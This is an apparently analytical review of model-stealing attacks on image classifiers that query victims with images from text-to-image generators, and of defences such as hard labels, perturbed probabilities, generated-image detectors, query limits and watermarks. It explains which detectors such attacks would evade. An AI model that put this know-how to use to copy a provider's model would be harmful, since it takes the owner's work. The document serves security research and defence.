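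Chest X-ray generators are also improving. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) introduces ChexGen, which produced more realistic X-rays than two earlier generators. But *CSEval* (2026) stresses that a medical image must show the condition in its prompt as well as look plausible, and that researchers have rarely measured whether images match their prompts. A mismatch does less harm in model stealing than in ordinary training, because the victim labels the image. If the attacker requests pneumonia and gets a healthy lung, the victim can still label the image correctly and the attacker can use it, but the attacker may end up with too few images of pneumonia.

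If no suitable generator exists, the attacker can adapt one with real images. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* describes combining textual inversion with LoRA, a small set of extra weights in the denoising network, because retraining the whole network takes a lot of compute. With one seed per class, the attacker would have only two images for PatchCamelyon and five for RetinaMNIST, which is probably too few to teach a generator a new kind of image.

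Another option is to alter ordinary photographs to suit the victim's field instead of generating medical images. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025) describes such an attack on medical models that process both images and text. The attack needs no medical data.

### Why a newer generator may not help

For everyday objects, at least with class-name prompts, there is evidence against Zhuang and colleagues' expectation that more powerful generators will improve their attack. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on real photographs.

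| Training images | Year of generator | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (large) | 2024 | 28.2% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% |

The newer generators followed prompts more closely but tended to produce a narrow range of attractive images. Classifiers tended to be worse when trained on images from generators with higher CLIP scores, which measure how well images match their text. An attacker who chose a generator by its CLIP score could therefore end up with a worse classifier.

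Detailed captions improved the shapes and layout of the images but hardly improved their texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote these captions from real training images, which an attacker wouldn't normally have. They also labelled each image with the class in its prompt, whereas in an attack the victim's predictions would correct some of the wrong labels. For tissue images, how well the generator can depict tissue probably matters more than these effects, since purple gradients would be of little use even if they were varied.

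### CLIP models for satellite images

A CLIP model trained on satellite images might help an attacker find prompts and filter images, but a model that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. *Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-type models on twelve satellite and aerial datasets, using several templates such as "an overhead image of a {class}". On EuroSAT, without any training examples, a large general CLIP model reached 63.3%, compared with 69.7% for the satellite model SkyCLIP and 42.9% for RemoteCLIP, another satellite model. On AID, a collection of aerial scenes, RemoteCLIP did far better than general CLIP. *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training for Multi-Source Remote Sensing Data* (2026) also reports a large gain on AID, from 66.4% with CLIP to 85.2% with a model designed for several types of sensor.

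Longer descriptions didn't reliably improve classification. Descriptions from the language model LLaMA-3.1 lowered the large CLIP model's average accuracy over the twelve datasets from 66.4% to 63.7%. Baltzi and colleagues raised this accuracy to 68.5% by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector before comparing the images with the text. An attacker could apply the same correction when filtering generated images, since it requires only a batch of images and no queries.

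These models could also make the attack unnecessary for someone who knows the class names and only wants a satellite classifier, because downloading one might work better. SkyCLIP's 69.7% on EuroSAT is higher than the 65.9% that *Stealix* reached after 5,000 queries. The comparison is rough, because SkyCLIP is a much larger model and is given the class names, and Baltzi and colleagues tested it on the whole dataset, while *Stealix* used a fifth of it. Downloading a model also wouldn't help an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

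With a few labelled images, the gain can be much larger. In *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025), a satellite model called GeoRSCLIP rose from 53.2% on EuroSAT to 83.3% and 88.3% after training on two small sets of labelled images. An attacker with a few unlabelled satellite photographs could get the labels from the victim. This attacker may find a specialised CLIP model more useful as the starting point for the copy than as a guide for writing prompts.

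## How much of the copy comes from the victim

A satellite version of CLIP can classify EuroSAT images about as well as a stolen copy, without querying the victim. The same may be true for many other victims. CLIP and Stable Diffusion have already learned what cats, sofas and trucks look like from huge collections of captioned pictures, so an attacker who uses them may need the victim for little more than labeling images. A person, another model or the prompt itself could provide those labels instead. If so, an accurate copy is weak evidence that the attacker took much from the victim.

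### What the victim's labels are worth

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection to model stealing in general. Papers usually assume that the attacker saves money on both collecting and labelling data. Shafran and colleagues found that this is often untrue, because many attacks rely on images like those the victim was built for, which the attacker has to obtain. Access to such images affected the results more than the method of choosing queries did.

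The *Stealix* experiments fit this finding. On CIFAR-10, copies trained with *Stealix* were 22 points more accurate than copies trained with a fixed prompt, but training on the victim's own images added another 27. On EuroSAT, the two gains were 15 and 30 points. PASCAL was the exception, because its training set is very small.

If an attacker already has suitable images, querying the victim can save only the work of labeling them. Shafran and colleagues found that training on the victim's labels was generally no better than training on the true labels. They found exceptions when the attacker had little data, perhaps because a victim's soft labels contain more information per image than a single true class.

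The cost argument can be written as a formula. Suppose training a model from scratch takes $n$ images and training a copy takes $m$. Collecting an image costs $c$, a person labels it for $h$, and a query costs $q$. Stealing then saves

$$n(c+h)-m(c+q)$$

Suppose an image costs 10 cents to collect and 2 cents to label (both invented prices), and a query costs 0.2 cents, the higher price given in *Knockoff Nets*. For 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the data for training from scratch costs 6,000 dollars and stealing costs 5,100, a saving of 15%. If the copy needs 60,000 images, stealing costs 6,120 dollars and saves nothing. Medical images cost more to label because they need a specialist. At 2 dollars per label, the data for training from scratch would cost 105,000 dollars.

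Zhu and colleagues accept that earlier work exaggerated the savings, but present E3 as proof that a cheap attack is still possible.

An attacker with an image generator no longer has to collect images. But each generated image already has a label, the class it was meant to show, so querying the victim is worthwhile only if the victim's labels are better.

### The same images without the victim's labels

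Zhuang and colleagues tested how much of the copy comes from the victim using images from DA-Fusion, which learns a new word for each class from one real image. They trained one copy on the victim's labels and another on the classes the images were meant to show, with 500 images per class.

| Victim's images | Victim's labels | Intended classes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 59.0% | 29.9% | 29.1 |
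| PASCAL | 16.4% | 10.7% | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 18.9% | 7.8 |
| DomainNet | 28.4% | 17.9% | 10.5 |

The victim's labels helped on all four datasets, roughly doubling or slightly more than doubling the copy's lead over random guessing. Guessing would score about 10%, or 5% on PASCAL, which has twenty classes.

With hard labels, the two training sets differ only on images where the victim's label is not the intended class, so the gain must come from correcting those labels. Suppose the attacker generates 500 images for "River" and 180 of them look more like highways. Labelling all 500 "River" trains the copy to confuse the two classes. Using the victim's labels moves the 180 misleading images to "Highway", where they are useful examples. This probably explains the large gain on EuroSAT, where DA-Fusion often produced blocks of colour that had little to do with the intended class.

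Zhuang and colleagues show that DA-Fusion's images need better labels. They conclude that querying the victim is essential even for an attacker with one real image per class, but they didn't test whether CLIP or any other model could supply those labels instead.

They also didn't repeat the test with images from *Stealix*, where the difference might be smaller. On CIFAR-10, the best *Stealix* prompts reached a prompt consistency of nearly 100%, so the victim would assign the intended class to almost all images from those prompts. On EuroSAT, the average was 73.7%, so the victim would change about 130 of every 500 labels. It would change more labels for images from weaker prompts.

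Discarding the victim's labels would not remove its influence from *Stealix*, which also uses the victim's predictions to help choose prompts. A copy trained with the images' intended classes as labels could still benefit from thousands of queries. A proper no-query control needs images generated without using the victim.

Shi and colleagues come close to this for CIFAR-10, because their fixed class-name prompt needs no feedback. Their copy gained 7.3 points when they continued its training with the victim's labels for all 200,000 images, close to the 7.8 points for DA-Fusion. Some of the 7.3 points may come from the extra training.

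There is also some evidence that CLIP can provide useful labels. In Wei and colleagues' distillation experiments, CLIP's labels worked better than the classes the images were meant to show. But CLIP had also guided the creation of those images, so its labels may have suited them unusually well.

A prompt can't supply soft labels, which give a probability for every class. When Zhuang and colleagues trained copies on the same *Stealix* images with soft instead of hard labels, accuracy improved on all four datasets. But CLIP also produces these probabilities, so this advantage isn't unique to the victim.

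### CLIP as the classifier

An attacker who knows the class names can classify images with CLIP, without using the generator or the victim. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) measured how well this works for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large model trained on two billion captioned images. *Stealix* uses an OpenCLIP model of this type to search for prompts.

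| Test images | Victim | *Stealix* copy | OpenCLIP without training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 49.6% | 97.4% |
| PASCAL | 82.7% | 40.0% | 77.6% |
| EuroSAT | 98.2% | 65.9% | 71.7% |
| PatchCamelyon | 91.2% | 62.2% | 53.6% |

OpenCLIP, the model used to find the prompts, is more accurate than the victim on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who only wants to classify such images has no reason to steal this victim. Memorised test images are unlikely to explain OpenCLIP's higher accuracy. Cherti and colleagues found near-duplicates of only 0.03% of CIFAR-10 in a related collection of 400 million training images.

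The PASCAL scores come from different test sets. Zhuang and colleagues used 1,449 images and labelled each by its largest object, while Cherti and colleagues used the 2007 edition of the dataset. *Benchmark*, a comparison of CLIP models by the software company Jina AI, notes that those photographs can contain objects from several classes, so the score depends on which object counts as the right answer. This could change the result by several points, but probably not by the 38 points that separate OpenCLIP from the copy.

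The lead on EuroSAT is less certain. Zhuang and colleagues tested on a fifth of the dataset, and the other evaluation may have used a different selection. Cherti and colleagues report 71.0% for the same model in another table, and Jina AI measured 72.6%. More importantly, two other large OpenCLIP models scored 65.2% and 64.8%, slightly below the *Stealix* copy.

This comparison doesn't include DomainNet. But OpenCLIP reached 89.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes, so it would probably do well on DomainNet's ten classes too.

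The comparison is unfair to *Stealix* in one respect, because its attacker has no class names and so can't write the prompts that CLIP needs. That attacker could still train a classifier on the vectors from CLIP's image encoder, using labels from the victim. Cherti and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these vectors with ten labelled CIFAR-100 images per class, and it reached 84.7% accuracy. Getting that many labels from the victim would take only 1,000 queries. But they used real images with true labels, so generated images would probably work less well.

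Other attacks also look weaker against this baseline. With 2,000 hard-label queries, the *DiMEx* copies agreed with their victims on between 20% and 55% of test images across five datasets. OpenCLIP's accuracy on the same datasets ranged from 56% to 98% and was higher than the copy's agreement on every one. With 100,000 queries, *DiMEx* was far ahead on house numbers and traffic signs but still behind on the three sets of everyday objects. Accuracy and agreement are different measures, but that can hardly explain gaps as large as the one on CIFAR-100, where the 2,000-query copy had 20% agreement and OpenCLIP had 85% accuracy.

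CLIP is of little use on medical images. It scored 53.6% on PatchCamelyon, barely better than guessing. For diabetic eye disease, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 scored 23.8%, while a much smaller version scored 73.4%. Jina AI recommends the smaller model for labelling these images, which is probably a mistake. Two other models in Jina AI's comparison scored 73.3%, and such similar scores suggest that all three label almost every eye healthy.

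Prompt-based stealing therefore involves a trade-off. For everyday objects, the generator produces good images, but CLIP can usually classify the real ones without the victim. For tissue images, the victim has learned distinctions that CLIP hasn't, but the generator can't produce suitable queries. EuroSAT lies between the two, because the generator can produce usable images and the victim is 26 points more accurate than OpenCLIP. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned OpenCLIP on labelled images from eight tasks, including EuroSAT, and its EuroSAT accuracy rose to 98.9%. So a lack of labelled satellite images had limited its accuracy, and a victim can provide those labels.

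### What an attacker could still gain

An attacker who wants a smaller model than CLIP doesn't need to steal from this particular victim. They can distill CLIP instead by training a small model on its outputs, as Chen and colleagues and Wei and colleagues did. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 has 632 million parameters in its image encoder alone, compared with about 11 million in the ResNet-18 that Zhuang and colleagues use for their copies.

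Private categories give an attacker a better reason to query the victim. A company may have its own definition of "not safe for work" or its own grades for product faults. CLIP can match images to the usual meaning of such a name, but an attacker can learn the company's own rules only from the victim's answers. The content-moderation classifier that Zhuang and colleagues attacked is a realistic example, but they didn't test CLIP on it, so we don't know how much the classifier's private training data added.

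An attacker may also want the copy to make the same mistakes as the victim. *ML-Doctor (2021)*, a study of several kinds of attack on machine learning models, describes stealing a model as a step towards attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as adversarial images. A copy that makes different mistakes may be less useful for these attacks, even if it is more accurate.

### When agreement is evidence of theft

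Even high agreement between two models doesn't prove that one is a copy of the other. If they have accuracies $a$ and $v$ on the same test images, their agreement must satisfy

$$a+v-1\ \leq\ \text{agreement}\ \leq\ 1-|a-v|$$

Agreement between two accurate models has a lower limit because both must be right on many of the same images, and an upper limit because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right.

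Measured by agreement on CIFAR-10's standard test set, OpenCLIP is a better copy of Zhuang and colleagues' victim model than the *Stealix* copy is, even though OpenCLIP was trained without any of the victim's outputs. OpenCLIP must agree with the victim on at least 91.2% of the images, while the *Stealix* copy can agree on at most 55.8%.

A more specific measure is the share of the victim's mistakes that the copy repeats:

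$$S=\frac{\text{images where the victim is wrong and the copy gives the same answer}}{\text{images where the victim is wrong}}$$

The victim misclassifies 620 of the 10,000 test images. OpenCLIP misclassifies 258, so it can repeat at most 42% of the victim's mistakes. A copy that repeated 70% of them would have learned something beyond OpenCLIP's general knowledge.

Published results sometimes give a minimum for $S$. When agreement is higher than the copy's accuracy, the difference has to come from shared mistakes. For Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copy, agreement was 1.1 points higher than accuracy, so the copy repeated the victim's mistakes on at least 1.1% of the test images, or about a tenth of the images the victim got wrong. For their comparison model, trained on the victim's own training set, the minimum for $S$ was 36%. The true shares could be much higher in both cases.

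Shared mistakes are evidence of theft only if the copy repeats more of the victim's mistakes than an independently trained model of similar accuracy does, because many models will give the same wrong answer for test images that are blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Zhuang and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether copies made with *Stealix* repeat more of the victim's mistakes than such a model would.

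### An experiment to separate the contributions

To find out what the victim's labels add, researchers could train three copies on the same images, one with labels from the victim, one with labels from CLIP and one with the intended classes as labels. All three would need the same network and training settings, and each would need several runs. The first round should use only hard labels. A second could compare soft labels from the victim and CLIP.

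The experiment should include two sets of 500 images per class, one from *Stealix* and one from varied class-name prompts written without feedback. Comparing the sets would help show how much the victim contributes by guiding the prompts, while comparing the victim's labels with CLIP's within each set would show what it contributes as a labeller. The CLIP labels should come from a different model from the one used to search for prompts, because the search already favours images that its own model matches to the prompt.

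Each copy should then be scored on its accuracy, its agreement with the victim, and the share of the victim's mistakes it repeats. The table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three labels give similar scores | The images matter, and their labels need little correction |
| Victim and CLIP labels give similar scores, and both beat the intended classes | The images need correct labels, but any good classifier can provide them |
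| Victim and CLIP labels give similar accuracy, but the victim's labels lead to more shared mistakes | The copy has learned the victim's particular behaviour |
| The victim's labels give higher accuracy and more shared mistakes | The victim provides both knowledge of the task and its own errors |

Labeling images with CLIP also requires no queries, so a second comparison should let CLIP label more images than the victim does. On the graphics card that Jina AI used, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 processed 91 images per second. At that speed it could label 5,000 images in under a minute and 200,000 in about 37 minutes, although generating that many images would take much longer.

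On CIFAR-10 and PASCAL, a copy trained on CLIP's labels would probably be about as accurate as one trained on the victim's. On EuroSAT, the victim's labels should be clearly better, since the victim makes far fewer mistakes than CLIP on satellite images. It is much harder to predict how many of the victim's mistakes each copy would repeat, because a few thousand generated images may include very few of the kind the victim gets wrong.

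## What defenders can do

A provider can change the answers its model returns, monitor the images it receives, or examine a suspected copy. These defences protect only what an attacker takes from the provider's model, and can't stop anyone from generating images or labelling them with CLIP. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) sorts defences for language models in the same way and argues that a single score can't cover all of them. Researchers developed many of the defences for image classifiers against attacks that sent noise or unrelated photographs, so natural-looking generated images are a harder test.

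### Returning only the top class

The simplest defence is to return only hard labels. This has almost no downside, and it defeats attacks such as DFME that depend on small changes in the victim's probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues assume the victim already does this.

Prompt learning still works because prompt consistency depends only on the top class. Fixed prompts are also unaffected because their wording doesn't depend on the classifier's answers.

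Hard labels hinder the attacker later, when training the copy, because they hide how close each image lies to a class boundary. The copy therefore needs more images to learn where the boundaries are, which is why the *Stealix* copies were less accurate with hard labels even though they trained on the same images. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that hard labels slow the attack but don't prevent it.

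The results in *DiMEx* fit this conclusion, although the paper explains its hard-label search poorly. Across the five datasets, hard labels lowered the copy's agreement with the victim by 8 to 17 points with 2,000 queries, but by only 2 to 6 points with 100,000. On every dataset, 10,000 hard-label queries produced a better copy than 2,000 soft-label queries, and the extra 8,000 would cost $8 to $16 at the prices in *Knockoff Nets*.

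The effect of hiding the probabilities also depends on how confident the victim is. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) copied a CIFAR-10 victim whose median probability for the top class was above 0.99999. Its soft labels were practically hard labels, and the copies reached 81.4% accuracy with soft labels and 81.6% with hard ones. In *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), hard labels lowered accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on Tiny ImageNet. Both teams queried the victim with its own training images, on which a classifier is usually most confident. The victim is probably less confident on generated images, so hiding the probabilities may lower the accuracy of a prompt-based attacker's copy more.

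Honest customers lose something as well. A doctor who receives only the answer "tumour" can't tell whether the classifier was 51% or 99% sure.

### Altering the probabilities

A provider can instead keep returning probabilities but alter them so that a copy trained on them is less accurate. Ullah and Khojasteh propose testing whether such a defence reduces the copy's accuracy more than the victim's, since otherwise the provider might as well deploy a worse model. They adapted an existing defence for language models to image classifiers, and it failed this test. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the copy's accuracy by 5.9 points and the victim's by 12.2.

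Their own version, ADS-C, never changes the top class. The provider trains a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's copy and makes two variants of it, one slightly worse and one slightly better. If the worse variant gives class $k$ a higher probability than the better one does, raising that class's probability in the answer should harm a copy. $\Delta_k$ measures this difference, and the service returns probabilities proportional to

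$$p_k\,e^{\lambda(x)\,\Delta_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the victim's real probability, and $\lambda(x)$ sets the strength of the change for image $x$. ADS-C uses the greatest strength, up to a fixed limit, that keeps the top class slightly ahead of the others.

The earlier answer was 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for horse. If $\Delta$ is 0 for dog, 2 for cat and 3 for horse, the strength can rise to about 0.49 before cat comes too close to dog. At that strength, the service returns about 0.44 for dog, 0.42 for cat and 0.14 for horse. Dog is still the top class, but the copy is trained to rate cat as almost equally likely.

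The table gives accuracies at the strongest setting in the main tests.

| Victim's images | Victim | Copy, real probabilities | Copy, altered probabilities | Copy, top class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.1% | 47.8% | 34.5% | not reported |

Training a copy on altered probabilities worked much worse than training it without probabilities. But the last column also shows the defence's limit. ADS-C never changes the top class, so an attack that uses only the top class gets the same information as before. *Stealix* was designed for attacks that see only the top class, so ADS-C would affect neither its prompts nor the hard labels used to train its copy.

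A provider whose customers need only the top class could therefore get the same protection against *Stealix* more simply by returning hard labels. ADS-C would also be worse for customers who use the probabilities, since they would see 0.44 for dog when the victim model's estimate was 0.70.

### Detecting generated images

Many detectors compare a customer's images with one another or with the images the victim normally receives. PRADA measures the distances between a customer's queries and checks whether they follow a normal distribution. FDINet looks for unusual patterns in the victim's internal features. *FlowGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for energy systems, points out that both methods must collect enough queries from one customer before they can detect an attack.

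Detectors that look for unusual queries can more easily flag images from a generator trained from scratch, because those images often look like noise. A pre-trained generator can produce a realistic image of a cat, and the victim model's features for it will usually resemble those for a photograph. This makes it harder for the detector to distinguish an attacker from a customer who submits many cat photos.

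*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detects traces left by image generators. Generators build an image by repeatedly enlarging a smaller one, which leaves faint traces even when the result looks natural. Model-Guardian passes each query through a network trained to tell generated images from real ones, and calculates how strongly each pixel affects the output. The resulting map mostly removes what the image shows and keeps the traces. The map then goes to three classifiers, one trained on images from DFME, one on images from an older type of generator, and one on images from a diffusion model called ADM. Model-Guardian flags the query if any of them classifies the image as generated.

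Yang and colleagues tested the detector on images from six diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1. The table shows the percentage of batches of 50 images that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1 | Average of six diffusion models | Real images (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SEAT (looks for many similar queries) | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| FDINet | 80 | 81 | 1 |
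| Model-Guardian | 94 | 97 | 1 |

FDINet had flagged 90% of DFME's batches, so more realistic images made its task harder. PRADA's detection rate of zero is weak evidence about the effect of realism, because PRADA also missed every DFME batch of this size. Model-Guardian's result is impressive because five of the six diffusion models weren't used in its training. However, all six date from 2021 or 2022, and Yang and colleagues didn't test newer generators.

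Model-Guardian's copying experiments used seven attacks with other generators, soft labels and 10 to 20 million queries. None used the diffusion images to copy a victim. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the accuracy of DFME's copy from 88.1% to 11.8%, and no attack produced a copy with accuracy above 15%. The victim's accuracy stayed at 95.5%.

Model-Guardian responds to flagged images in two ways. It adds the same number to every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. With 0.5 added, the answer for the dog becomes 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. Once a customer has sent 50,000 images, it also ends their access if more than half were flagged. Ending access was the more effective measure. DFME's copy reached 15.2% when Model-Guardian only ended access, and 53.5% when it only altered the probabilities.

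These results therefore don't carry over to *Stealix*, which uses 5,000 queries in total to attack a ten-class victim. The altered probabilities keep the same top class, and the cut-off applies only after ten times as many queries. A provider could check customers much earlier, but Yang and colleagues warn that earlier checks are more likely to cut off honest customers.

### What false alarms cost

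When attackers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Suppose one batch in a thousand comes from an attacker using Stable Diffusion. Of 100,000 batches, 100 would be part of an attack, and Model-Guardian would flag 94 of them. At the 2% false-alarm rate from the Stable Diffusion test, it would also flag 1,998 honest batches, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct.

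For single images, the average false-alarm rate was 4.1%. A customer who sends 50,000 real photographs would have about 2,060 flagged, far fewer than the 25,000 needed to lose access. The flagged photographs would still get the right top class, but with misleading probabilities.

Honest customers who send generated images face a greater risk of being mistaken for attackers. Model-Guardian assumes that honest customers send only real images, but a website might use a content-moderation classifier because its users upload generated ones. For such a service, a generated image is very weak evidence of an attack.

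The check also takes time. Converting one 256-by-256-pixel image took 0.077 seconds, or about 21 hours of computing for a million images.

### Looking for a search in the sequence

*DiMEx* tests a defence called the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble, which combines two checks. This appears to be the only 2026 test of a defence against copying classifiers with Stable Diffusion images.

The first check compares the victim's answer with those of several smaller models, each trained on part of the victim's data. If too few agree, the service flags the image. The idea is that an image chosen to lie near the victim's class boundary will often fall on the other side of another model's boundary.

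The second check looks for steady drift across successive queries. Write $h_t$ for the victim's feature vector for query $t$ and $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$ for the step from the previous query. The drift score is the average cosine similarity between neighbouring steps in a window of recent queries:

$$S=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\cos\big(v_{t-j},\,v_{t-j+1}\big)$$

If the features keep moving in the same direction, the score approaches 1. The service flags the customer when the score exceeds a threshold.

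The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% |
| Agreement among models only | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| Drift only | 41.2% | 0.5% |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% |

The fall in attack success from 84.9% to 21.6% is large, but *DiMEx* never defines the term. It could mean the copy's agreement with the victim or the share of queries that go undetected. The 84.9% doesn't match the agreement reported for the attack on CIFAR-10 at any budget.

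There is also a problem with the drift score. *DiMEx* states that honest traffic scores about 0, like a random walk, but independent images should score about −0.5. The steps of a random walk are independent, but here only the images are. Each image ends one step and begins the next, so it enters the two steps with opposite signs. If the features have variance $\sigma^2$, the product of neighbouring steps averages $-\sigma^2$ and the squared length of a step averages $2\sigma^2$, which gives a score of about −0.5.

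This would help the defender by widening the gap between honest traffic and a steady search. However, the *DiMEx* attack sends clouds of similar pictures, each made by adding fresh noise to the same latent code. The pictures within a cloud don't move in a steady direction, so they should also score about −0.5. It is unclear why the drift check worked as well as reported.

The drift check is unlikely to help against fixed prompts. Images generated from "a photo of a cat" are independent draws, so they should score the same as honest traffic, however alike they look. *Stealix* searches for its prompts, but it generates ten images from each one and starts every new prompt from random tokens, so its features are also unlikely to drift steadily. *DiMEx* tested the drift check only against its own attack.

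The agreement check may affect honest customers more than attackers who use fixed prompts. Fixed prompts mostly produce easy images, on which the smaller models would agree with the victim. An honest customer's blurred or unusual photograph is more likely to make the models disagree, and that customer probably needs the answer more. A 1.4-point loss of accuracy would mean 14,000 fewer correct answers per million queries. The drift check could also flag honest customers who send gradually changing images, such as frames from a slowly moving camera.

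### Limiting the number of queries

Defenders can limit access or charge per query without having to recognise an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off between protecting a model and providing a good service. The attack in *Stealix* illustrates this trade-off. The victim's answers start to influence the prompts only after 100 queries per class, so a limit of 1,000 queries for a ten-class victim would remove that feedback, but few businesses could use a service that stopped after 1,000 images.

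Higher prices would also hurt honest customers. If a provider raised its price from 2 dollars per thousand images to 200, an attack with 5,000 queries would cost 1,000 dollars instead of 10, but an honest customer with a million images would pay 200,000 dollars instead of 2,000.

A query limit does little to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier, since Shi and colleagues' copy got most of its accuracy from the class names. It does more for a EuroSAT classifier, because an attacker needs that classifier's labels. Limits are therefore most useful for a classifier that has learned something public models haven't.

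### Identifying a copy afterwards

Watermarking can help the owner prove that an attack took place, but it doesn't stop one. The owner chooses a secret set of trigger images and trains the victim model to assign them a planted label, such as "frog" for images that contain a certain pattern. If a suspected copy assigns the same labels to the trigger images, it probably learned them from the victim model. The check requires only the suspected copy's top class for each image.

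Accurate models agree on most images even when neither is a copy, so agreement is weak evidence of theft. The planted mistakes avoid this problem because an independently trained model is unlikely to make them. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) counts a watermark as successful only if the check both identifies stolen models and clears innocent ones.

Getting the planted answers into the copy is difficult because the attacker doesn't have the trigger images. The copy has to pick up the watermark from the victim's answers to other images. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied why this often fails and found that a victim can process unusual triggers with different neurons from those it uses for ordinary images. The copy then learns the ordinary task without the watermark. DeepTracer instead combines shrunken images from four of the victim's own classes into each trigger, so that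 the watermark relies on features the copy needs anyway.

Mei and colleagues simulate the theft while training the victim. They train a copy on the victim's answers, check whether the copy gives the planted answers, and adjust the victim's weights so that the watermark transfers better. This lowered the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 90.1% to 89.5%. The table shows the percentage of triggers for which CIFAR-10 copies gave the planted answer.

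| Watermark | Photographs, soft labels | Photographs, hard labels | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (adds an unrelated pattern) | 1.2 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
| EWE (ties triggers to ordinary features) | 15.0 | 0.6 | 87.4 |
| SSW-S (adjusts triggers with a simulated copy) | 89.6 | 72.4 | 100 |
| T2S (Mei and colleagues) | 99.9 | 97.6 | 100 |

Hard labels nearly erased the two older watermarks, so a provider that uses both defences may find that hard labels weaken its watermark. T2S survived much better, though on CIFAR-100 its rate of planted answers fell from 95.4% with soft labels to 68.7% with hard ones. The lower rate is still strong evidence of copying, because with 500 triggers the hard-label copy would give about 343 planted answers, while independently trained models gave fewer than one on average.

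Mei and colleagues didn't test whether the T2S watermark carries over to copies trained on images from a text-to-image model. It might, because T2S also survived when they queried the victim with photographs from other collections. A copy doesn't have to be accurate to carry the watermark, since DFME's CIFAR-100 copy gave every planted answer with only 30.8% accuracy. But the tests with photographs used 50,000 queries and DFME used 20 million, while a *Stealix* copy learns from 5,000 hard labels, which may be too few to pass on the watermark.
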